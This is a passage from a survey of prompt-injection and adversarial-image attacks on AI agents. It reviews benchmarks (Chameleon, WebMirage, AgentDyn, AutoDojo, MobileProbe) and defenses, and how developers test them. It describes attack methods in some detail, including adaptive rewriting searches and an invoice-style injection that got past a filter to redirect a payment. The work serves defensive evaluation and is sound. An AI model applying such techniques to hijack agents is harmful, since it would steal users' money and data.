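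The ablation helps separate these explanations. The version without the simulator trained on 100 screenshots collected by hand and still beat the older method by a factor of two to three. The simulator therefore cannot account for the whole gap, although this version kept the attention term and had eight times as many screenshots. The version without the attention term is more informative because it uses the same basic objective as the older attacks, the loss on the target command, and differs mainly in its training pages. It reached 28.0% and 42.6%, compared with 6.8% and 11.1%. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on enough different pages, and little from a better objective.

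Chameleon images transferred only between related models. UI-TARS and OS-Atlas are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, and on one site images trained on OS-Atlas fooled Qwen2-VL 19% of the time. No images transferred between LLaVA and the other three models in either direction. An attacker would therefore need to know roughly which model the victim uses.

The main experiments also scored the command the model wrote, not what a browser did with it. Zhang and colleagues ran one complete agent in a sealed copy of NetEase Cloud Music. Asked to open the first recommended playlist, the agent opened the attacker's promotional site instead. This showed that the attack can work from start to finish, but the page was static, so the demonstration did not test the page changes that the study was about.

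In *AgentHijack*, attacks produced the attacker's text far more often than the intended effect. In 600 cases across five agents, the model wrote the text 84.5% of the time. The agent's software recognized the intended action in 47.0% of cases, and the command had its intended effect on the computer in 20.3%. UI-TARS-1.5 wrote the text every time but never caused the effect. Liu and colleagues checked the text on stored screenshots and the other two measures on live pages, so some of the drop comes from rendering and cropping.

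Chameleon still outperforms the older patches, though these weaknesses make the size of its advantage uncertain. An ordinary user who uploaded one of the older patches should expect a much lower success rate than its developers published. But the agents were more vulnerable than the failure of those patches suggested. On OS-Atlas, the older patches reached a 7% success rate, while another image of the same kind reached 33% on the same pages.

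### When the right answer moves too

Han, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) that a changing page can also change which command the attacker needs. For example, an attacker who sells a carpet may want the agent to click on it. If the carpet is item 3 on the page used for tuning, the attacker trains the image to produce "click 3". If the carpet becomes item 7 when the page reloads, the image may still make the model produce "click 3", but the agent will then click on a competitor's carpet.

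The WebMirage attack recalculates the item's number on every training page. The team also traced which parts of the model's reply the agent's software uses and trained the attack only on those. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The researchers counted a success only when the browser clicked on the attacker's item. They ran 2,250 tasks with six open models. Most of the tasks used 13 real websites, where a controlled browser swapped in the altered image without uploading anything. Using real websites removes some of the doubt about Chameleon's generated pages, but the headline figure of 91.9% comes from the page arrangements used for tuning. A separate test with an agent called SeeAct compared those arrangements with new ones on four groups of websites (retail, accommodation, home services and tutoring).

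| Attack | Familiar arrangements | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv, tuned on one screenshot | 8–20% | 0–5.5% |
| Chameleon, adapted by Han and colleagues | 6–20% | 0–12.5% |
| WebMirage | 69–98% | 61–95% |

WebMirage's success rate fell by at most about eight percentage points. A more controlled test used shopping pages with four suitable products. Replacing the three competing products reduced success from 97% to 91%, moving the attacker's product reduced it to 86%, and doing both reduced it to 80%. The product's position mattered more than the products around it, as the *AgentHijack* test would suggest, but an attack trained for changes in position still usually succeeded when the product moved.

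Chameleon's low scores here are as questionable as the scores it reported for its predecessor. Its original command named a web address, which is the same wherever the image appears. Han and colleagues replaced it with a command to click one fixed item number, which is bound to fail when the numbers change. They also halved its pixel limit to 16/255, the limit they used for WebMirage. The result shows that Chameleon is poorly suited to this task, but it is weak evidence of how well Chameleon does the task it was designed for.

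WebMirage also needs full access to the model. Its images worked 81–94% of the time on close relatives of the model they were trained on, but 4.5–24% on models from other families.

### Noise and random labels

Zhang and colleagues tried three defenses against Chameleon. A warning in the agent's instructions did almost nothing, and a second model that checked each action helped a little. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 to every uploaded image worked far better. On RedNote, it cut the attack's success rate from 60.8% to 11.8% on LLaVA and from 26.4% to 1.1% on OS-Atlas, but it visibly degraded the images.

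The images in this test had not been trained to survive noise, so the test covered only a fixed attack. An attacker who expected noise could add it at random while training the images, much as Athalye and colleagues did with random resizing.

The same noise worked less well against WebMirage, which still succeeded 81.4% of the time even though its changes to the image were half as large as Chameleon's. Doubling the noise cut WebMirage's success rate to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of the tasks it had completed without noise. Han and colleagues also do not report retraining the attack against the noise, so even these figures may overstate how well the defense works.

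A defense designed specifically against WebMirage replaces the item labels with random six-character codes at every step. On shopping tasks, it reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%. Clean utility also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, because the models could not handle the codes.

### Readable text and pages the agent never opens

Pixel attacks need the model's parameters, so their results are weak evidence about agents that run on closed commercial models. Attackers can still show those agents readable text. *VPI-Bench* (2025) placed visible malicious instructions on web pages in 306 test cases. These attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% of the time against agents that control a browser.

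Placement affects readable text as well. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), text at the top of an image worked best on every model, with success rates from 47% to 85%. Fading the text until it nearly matched the background cut the rate from 47% to zero on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On a simulated networking site in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick were in the "About" section of a profile. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that placement also matters for agents that read files and messages, but that reading order makes little difference.

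An agent may also never see an attack that is planted in the wrong place. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate phone apps, using 83 cases in which an attacker plants a message or a fake dialog box. Existing benchmarks choose the page for the attack in advance, usually after a person has worked through the task. When the researchers did the same, two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached the planted content in 12–13% of cases, and GUI-Owl, a small open model, missed it in 23%. A benchmark would count all of these cases as successful resistance. Even an attack that worked every time GUI-Owl saw it would score only 77%.

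The researchers then chose the page by watching where each agent went on an earlier run. This cut the share of missed attacks to between 4% and 6%. Some misses remained because an agent can take different routes through the same task.

They also compared kinds of attack text on these better-chosen pages. Templates from existing benchmarks succeeded 7–8% of the time on the two Gemini agents and 34.5% on GUI-Owl, the agent that strayed from the planted pages most often. Text that a program rewrote after each failure succeeded 85–86% of the time on all three agents. The program had up to 15 rounds per case, with feedback from the agent's behavior, so part of its lead comes from repetition. An older jailbreak search, adapted to phones and given the same 15-round limit, reached 55–78%.

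## Agent benchmarks with open-ended tasks and adaptive injections, 2026

In their phone tests, Jin and colleagues changed both where an attack appeared and what it said. Two 2026 benchmarks for agents that use email, banking and similar software build on AgentDojo and each change one condition. In AgentDojo, an agent can plan most tasks in advance, and the usual attack is a stored template. *AgentDyn*, from February, replaced the tasks. *AutoDojo*, from June, instead replaced the template with an attacker that learns from its results. *AutoDojo* also ran that attacker on AgentDyn's tasks, so there are results for all four combinations of task set and attack type.

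| | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks mostly planned in advance | AgentDojo with its template | *AutoDojo* on AgentDojo's tasks |
| Open-ended tasks | *AgentDyn* | *AutoDojo* on the open-ended tasks |

### Tasks that need replanning

If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before opening the file. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A defense can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan, which blocks many injections and rarely interferes with the user's task.

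*AgentDyn* has 60 handwritten tasks in which the agent can't know every step at the start. For example, a payment of more than $500 triggers a one-time passcode, so the agent has to open an inbox that the user never mentioned. Every task contains at least one helpful instruction of this kind at a point the agent must pass. The tasks take 7.1 steps and involve 3.2 applications on average, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals in three settings (shopping, GitHub and daily life) gives 560 injection cases. Some of the attacks also appear in more plausible places. AgentDojo puts an injection in the main text of a person's own website, while AgentDyn puts it in an advertising banner, which a stranger could buy.

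The tests covered ten defenses, including four system-level ones, which restrict what the agent may do instead of judging what it reads:

- The tool filter is the simple defense that Debenedetti and colleagues had tested, which picks the agent's tools in advance.
- CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but can't call tools.
- Progent sets rules for which tool calls are allowed and updates them as the agent works.
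- DRIFT plans the actions in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan.

The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o.

| Defense | Clean utility | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
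| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each task accounts for 1.7 percentage points of clean utility, so the gain from prompt sandwiching is six tasks and may be due to chance. The losses lower in the table are much too large to be due to chance.

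PIGuard and ProtectAI could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but when it detected one, it discarded everything the tool had returned, including information the agent needed. The tool filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but were essential later. CaMeL can't revise its program, and it completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Progent had kept utility high on AgentDojo, but with more tools it made more permission errors, which eventually blocked almost every useful tool over a long task.

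The tenth defense, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model and did best overall, with 55% clean utility and an ASR of 9.0%. Its ASR on AgentDojo was 1.9%, so the same kind of stored attack succeeded more than four times as often in the new tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, the undefended model it was trained from, completed 10% of the tasks. Such a large gain from defensive training is surprising, and part of it may come from better tool use in general.

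These results show that the defenses had relied on easy tasks, but they exaggerate how much usefulness the defenses would lose for many users. Every task in the benchmark needs replanning, so a defense that sticks to a fixed plan is bound to score close to zero. Such a defense was bound to look good in earlier tests because 94% of those tasks needed no replanning. The benchmark also changed the length of the tasks, the number of tools and the helpful instructions together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The team also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because they otherwise often stopped at steps such as the passcode, where a real user might want them to pause.

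The low attack rates were still measured with a fixed string. Newer models resist that string without any defense. It succeeded 0.4% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 0.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that the team wrote by hand for the new scenarios raised these rates only to 2.1% and 3.0%. The team acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models and says its main aim was to measure utility.

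### An attacker that sees only its successes

The attacker in *AutoDojo* controls one piece of text in a document the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill. The attacker does not know which defense is running, which model the agent uses or what the user asked for, and learns only how often a text worked. This setup is meant to resemble a criminal who redirects payments and can count the ones that arrive but cannot see failed attempts.

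Several user requests may lead an agent to the same document, so the score of a text x is a count:

score(x) = number of those requests during which the agent carries out the attacker's goal

The search begins with AgentDojo's template and texts from two earlier attack methods, ranked by score. It then repeats three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best texts and their scores. It guesses why each one worked or failed and what kind of defense might be active, then recommends a change.
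2. The model writes one new text, usually by revising a leading text or combining two.
3. The program inserts the new text into the document, runs the defended agent on each request, and adds the result to the ranking.

After six rounds, the program returns the best new text. The program adapts to what the defense lets through, but it is a weaker attacker than the one in Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack, which assumes full knowledge of the defense.

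The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. The developers left out the office workspace because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 53% of its cases.

| Defense | Clean utility | ASR, stored template | ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder before each tool output | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
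| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

DataFilter is a language model that rewrites each tool output to remove injected instructions. It looked like the best filter because it barely reduced utility and cut the template's success rate by nearly four-fifths. It cut the adaptive attacker's success rate by only about a third.

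One PIGuard case shows how the new texts got through. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wanted the money sent elsewhere. The template directly instructed the agent to make a transfer, so PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The new text looked like part of an ordinary invoice with a changed account number and contained no sentence that read as a command. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

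Most of PIGuard's 28% attack success rate came from banking cases, where the attack succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 15% in Slack cases and 9% in travel cases. On the other four models, PIGuard's rate ranged from 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defense, so low rates on that model are mostly due to the model rather than the defense.

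The new search did better than four earlier adaptive methods against almost every defense when all were given the same number of test runs. The best of the four reached 18.1% on PIGuard. Two of them train an attacker model, which normally takes far more runs. Those two improved with their full published training budgets, but the new search still led on eight of the ten defenses.

### Why restricting actions resists rewording

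A filter classifies sentences as attacks or not, and an attacker can keep rewriting a sentence to get past it. CaMeL and ROPE instead check where the values in an action came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Anna the rent, and a planted message gives a new account number for Anna. ROPE blocks the payment because the number came from the message, not the user. Rewording the message as an order, an apology or an invoice doesn't change where the number came from.

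Progent derives its rules from the user's request, and for many requests those rules allow the agent only to read. If planted text then persuades the model to make a payment, the software will not carry it out. DRIFT held up less well, and the attack success rate against it more than doubled on each of the three main models. It relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to word the instruction to pass.

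Tracking origins creates a problem when the user wants the agent to rely on outside text. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill. The rule must then either block a legitimate payment or trust a document that an attacker may have written. This may partly explain why CaMeL cut GPT-4o-mini's clean utility from 66.7% to 26.3%. It cut the newer GPT-5.4-mini's from 77.2% to 52.6%. ROPE reduced clean utility less, by 7 points on GPT-4o-mini and 10.5 on GPT-5.4-mini.

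The good results call for caution for two reasons. First, Progent and DRIFT both use a second language model, and to save money the *AutoDojo* developers tuned the attacks against a cheaper second model than they used for the final scores. They describe the resulting attack rates as lower bounds. Second, four of the six developers helped build ROPE. *AutoDojo* also exposed weaknesses in PIGuard, which two of the developers had worked on, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism, but a re-test of ROPE by outsiders would carry more weight.

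### Vague requests

*AutoDojo* also divides user requests into three groups by how much of the task they leave to outside text. Some requests state the action and all its details, such as the new address to enter. Others state the action but leave the details to a document, as in a request to pay a bill in a file. The vaguest leave even the choice of action to the document, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list.

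On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases with full details, 31% of those with missing details and 54% of the vaguest cases. With ProtectAI, the figures were 4%, 19% and 46%. An attack in a to-do list doesn't need to look like one, because the user has already asked the agent to follow the list.

The evidence for the vaguest group is thin because the group contains only 4 AgentDojo tasks, which produce 24 attack cases. None of them are in the travel setting, where attacks generally did worst. The open-ended benchmark has 12 tasks this vague. The pattern appeared again in its shopping and GitHub settings but not in daily life, where the attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time in every group.

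The developers report that Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% in all three groups. This holds for the three models they focus on, but not for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where the adaptive attack got past Progent in 5 of the 24 vaguest cases (21%).

### Adaptive scores below the fixed ones

In several rows of the AgentDojo table, the adaptive attack did worse than the template it started from. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate fell from 50.4% with the template to 34.7% with the adaptive attack. This happened because the developers required the search to return a new text, even if one of its starting texts scored higher, so that they could measure what the rewriting added.

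A real attacker would keep the old, fixed injection wherever it worked better than the new, adaptive one. The attack rate on an undefended GPT-4o-mini is therefore at least 58.6%, and using the better injection for each target could raise it. The developers make the same point in an appendix, but their tables report results only for the new injections, so an adaptive score below the fixed one is not evidence of robustness.

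More information did not always improve attacks. In one test against PIGuard, the developers gave the language model the reason each text had failed and the filter's internal scores. The attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% because the model wrote texts that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent. Doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised the rate to 30.8%.

### Open-ended tasks and an adaptive attacker together

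The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the open-ended tasks under both kinds of attack. The developers did not run CaMeL, which needs a set of hand-written policies for each setting.

| Defense | Clean utility | ASR, stored template | ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 1.7% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| DataFilter | 41.7% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
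| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

Adding only open-ended tasks or only adaptive injections would have given a misleading picture of some defenses. Progent looks like a good choice under an adaptive attack on AgentDojo's tasks, with a 7.7% ASR and a 3.5-point loss of utility, but the agent could hardly do the open-ended tasks with it. A user with an equal mix of the two kinds of task could expect about 35% to succeed with Progent and 57% without it. DataFilter kept most of the agent's utility on both sets of tasks, but only the adaptive attack showed how little protection it gave.

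ProtectAI has the worst combination of task completion and security. With it, the agent completed one of the 60 tasks but still carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of cases overall and 47% of the daily-life cases. A filter can evidently remove instructions the user needs while letting the attacker's through.

ROPE was the only defense to do well on both measures with GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it held the adaptive attack's success rate to 0.7%, but clean utility fell from 36.7% to 25.0%.

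How a filter is installed also affects its score. With the same model, tasks and template, *AgentDyn* reports a clean utility of 16.7% and an ASR of 1.3% for PIGuard, while the later paper reports 25.0% and 6.6%. The later team removed only the sentences PIGuard flagged. The earlier team appears to have discarded the whole tool output, as it did with PromptGuard 2. Discarding the whole output is safer but makes the agent less useful.

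### PIGuard under three attackers

PIGuard's 28% is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues recorded with their search attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also from June 2026, ran a genetic search modeled on that attack.

| Attack | Agent's model | Attacker's budget and feedback | ASR, no defense | ASR, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
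| Nasr and colleagues, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 800 queries per scenario, with the filter's confidence | 100% | 71% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | Six new texts per target, with success counts only | 52% | 28% |
| Genetic search | Qwen3-4B | Up to 200 runs per case, with the agent's full transcript | 58% | 50% |

Part of the difference between 71% and 28% comes from the agents. The search by Nasr and colleagues always succeeded on the undefended agent, so PIGuard cut its success by 29%. PIGuard cut the success of the six-round search by 47%, which makes the two results closer in relative terms.

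The difference in tasks narrows the gap between the two results, because Nasr and colleagues left out banking, where the six-round search did best. The search's success rate against PIGuard was only about 11% in the Slack and travel cases, which both studies used. Nasr and colleagues also wrote a separate attack for each scenario, while the six-round search needed one text to work for several users. *AutoDojo* tested extra rounds and extra information, which made little or no difference, so the remaining gap probably has several causes. The 28% describes an attacker with few tries and little feedback, while the 71% comes from an attack closer to what PIGuard would have to withstand to count as secure.

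The task-alignment study's main comparison is less reliable. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the strongest attack against each defense rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save computation, the adaptive attacks on only 40. They chose those 40 because at least one simple attack had already worked on each of them when the model had no defense.

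The choice of the 40 cases could account for PIGuard's higher adaptive score. On average, fixed attacks beat PIGuard in 3.3% of the 420 cases, or about 14. If all 14 were among the 40 chosen, fixed attacks would succeed in 35% of that subset, slightly above the adaptive average of 33.8%. That is an extreme assumption, but the published averages don't rule it out.

Comparisons within the 40 cases are sound. The strongest attack succeeded in 23 of them without a defense and in 20 with the PIGuard filter, so PIGuard made little difference.

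The study uses the same 40 cases to test its own defense, RETA, which trains the model to explain how each action follows from the user's request before taking it. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 3 cases against RETA, compared with 10 against MetaSecAlign. Clean utility was 60.8%, about one percentage point below that of the undefended model. This is a promising result for a defense that leaves the agent free to replan. However, the six attacks were existing methods, and none was designed to corrupt the explanation step. The genetic search received a description of what an attacker could observe but not of how RETA works. The researchers also found cases where the model correctly identified an instruction as untrusted and then followed it anyway.

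Like Nasr and colleagues, the researchers left out system-level defenses, because holding the agent to a fixed plan makes the injection irrelevant in some tasks and keeps the agent from getting information it needs in others.

### Fifteen rounds against a model without memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured what an attacker gains from remembering its earlier attempts. The benchmark, presented at ICML, has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that must not reveal another user's password. A language model attacks for up to 15 rounds and sees every earlier reply, while the defending model starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

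Scored on the first round alone, the attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the conference gives a range of 8.3–19.0%.)

An attacker with 15 tries would succeed more often than one with a single try, even if it learned nothing along the way. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra tries, the researchers ran a smaller test in which every attacker had 15 tries but some could not see their earlier attempts. Attackers that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The test covered only three scenarios, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the model had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Even so, learning from replies seems to account for much of the increase.

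The defender's lack of memory is also a fixed condition, and it favors the attacker. In another test, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against models that started afresh and 31% of the time against models that remembered the conversation. Starting afresh is realistic for an agent that opens a new session for every email, but these attackers saw the models' replies, which an outsider rarely would. The models also had no tools, so the benchmark measures what they wrote, not what an agent would have done.

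Results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, the password attack succeeded 50% of the time against Claude, 10% against GPT and 5% against Gemini. When the models judged conference papers and an author's reply contained forged review scores, Gemini accepted the paper 43% of the time, while Claude and GPT almost never did. Adding a paragraph that told the models to distrust later additions that contradict the original material cut the success of such forgeries from 13 in 45 to zero, even though the attacker could adapt to it, but had no effect on the password attack.

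The scoring rule also affects the ranking. Under the main rule, Claude resisted attacks slightly better than GPT, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Jain and colleagues counted forbidden text anywhere in the output, including refusals, the attack rate rose to 15.2% for Claude and 10.8% for GPT.

Sixty-two successful attack sequences, saved and replayed unchanged, worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time on the other two. Transfer depended heavily on the direction. Attacks developed against GPT succeeded on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini succeeded on GPT in 6 of 114. A model can therefore look safe against a stored list of attacks mainly because they were written for a different model.

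## How developers test now, and the case for fixed tests

Government testers and at least some of the largest AI companies now test agents with adaptive attacks as well as stored ones, so they are applying the lesson of the re-tests. Their results are still hard to compare, because each organization chooses its own attackers, tasks and number of attempts.

### The US agent-hijacking exercise

CAISI's January 2025 exercise started with Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known hijacking attacks in the existing test much better than the previous version did. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, its British counterpart, then wrote new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

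They wrote the attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and scored them on tasks they had held back, so the 81% does not come from fitting the attacks to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, and CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment. These attacks were more flexible than the image patches, which failed when icons moved, but all four settings belong to the same simulated benchmark.

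CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added more serious goals, such as running a program from an untrusted web address or sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. It often got the agent to carry them out. The five goals in its test of repeated attempts differed greatly in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The file theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argued that a low success rate was no reason to ignore it.

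A later public contest, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, drew more than 400 participants, who made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, which was likely even for a very robust model given an average of about 19,000 attempts on each. The differences between models are more informative. The number of successful attacks varied sharply and did not consistently follow the models' general ability. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the other way around.

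### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models. In the test scenarios, a user has told Gemini something private, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation. An attacker wrote that email or invitation to get Gemini to pass on the private data with a second tool call.

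The attacker does not know what the user has said, so one text has to work in many conversations. For each scenario, the team generated 2,000 artificial conversations with different private data. At each step of the search, they tried the candidate text on a random batch of 25 to 50 conversations. They then scored the finished text on conversations they had held back. They compared this to methods that make adversarial images work from many viewpoints. But the user's request stayed the same, and each attack aimed for only one extra tool call.

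They used three search methods. In TAP, a language model rewrites its attacks. In the actor-critic method, one model writes the attack text and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the desired tool call more likely. Creating a highly successful attack text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

The team then tried eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and search method, adaptive attacks, which were tuned against the defended model, did at least as well as attacks tuned without the defense. In the other eight, they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that those defenses gave the search poor feedback without removing the weakness, much as masked gradients had done for image classifiers. They recommend running both kinds of attack, because a tester who ran only the adaptive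 ones would have underestimated the danger in those eight cases.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. On 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The table shows the results when the team reran the searches on the new model, with passport numbers as the target.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
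|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop is 47 percentage points, but an attacker would choose TAP, which still nearly always worked on the calendar tool. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The stored prompts covered five tools and three kinds of private data, so the 18% and the 94.6% come from different sets of cases, and the gap between them only roughly measures what adaptation adds. Shi and colleagues wrote that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

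Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The team cautioned that this defense probably fits their simple scenarios too closely and could hinder users who want the agent to share private data with someone they trust.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Many cards now have a separate section on prompt injection, including Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews.

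Anthropic has tested its models against an outside benchmark, adaptive attackers, and people in a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. It reports results separately for different uses, such as coding and operating a computer. For Claude Opus 4.8, it ran the bug bounty without the extra protections it adds to its products, so those results are for the model alone and probably overstate the risk to customers.

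In Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, attack success rates varied widely with the setting and number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, attacks never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. Against an agent operating a graphical desktop without added safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A company publishing a single number for this model could therefore have chosen one as low as 0% or as high as 78.6%. The two desktop rates for 200 attempts equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered only 14 scenarios.

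Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that an attacker ever broke, it is an excellent result. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, attackers averaged 0.82 successes per scenario and could have broken up to 82% of the scenarios once each.

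The same card also led to opposite conclusions. Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as broadly comparable to its recent predecessors, and noted the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be right, because Anthropic placed the model between two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests. Whether it improved depends on which of the two it is compared with.

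OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static jailbreak tests, multi-turn jailbreak tests and prompt injection in separate sections, so readers can at least tell which kind of test each score comes from. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for a sister model, which were 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore worked. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts would be 52%, though real attempts are often not independent.

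VentureBeat compared what the companies disclosed for slightly older models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not break them down by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. In its card for Gemini 3, Google claimed that the model resisted attacks better than earlier models but gave no absolute attack rates, so it had published less about Gemini 3 than its researchers had about Gemini 2.5.

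| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Outside benchmark, adaptive attackers, bug bounty | Benchmarks, outside testers | Automated adaptive search |
| Attempts | Up to 200 per scenario | No breakdown for GPT-5.2 | About 1,600 to 12,500 practice queries for Gemini 2.5, then one text |
| Separate results by setting | Yes | No for GPT-5.2 | Email and calendar for Gemini 2.5 |
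| Recent figure | 0.41% attack success on coding, Fable 5 | 97.13% robustness, GPT-6 Sol | No absolute rate for Gemini 3 |

These figures can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-6 Sol. The companies tested their models on different tasks against different attackers, and a model with an attack success rate of 0.41% on coding may have a much higher rate on a desktop. Even one company's cards can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, but based this partly on a new benchmark.

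### What fixed tests do well

A shared list of stored attacks would solve part of this problem. Any company could run the same texts on the same tasks, and outsiders could repeat the test. Fixed tests also need fewer queries. Google's 1,799 stored prompts take 1,799 runs, while a single TAP attack on a single Gemini 2.5 scenario took 2,160 queries, and one beam search on Gemini 2.0 took 125,188. Developers who want to check every new version of a model, perhaps several times a week, can't practically run attacks like these for each tool and each kind of private data.

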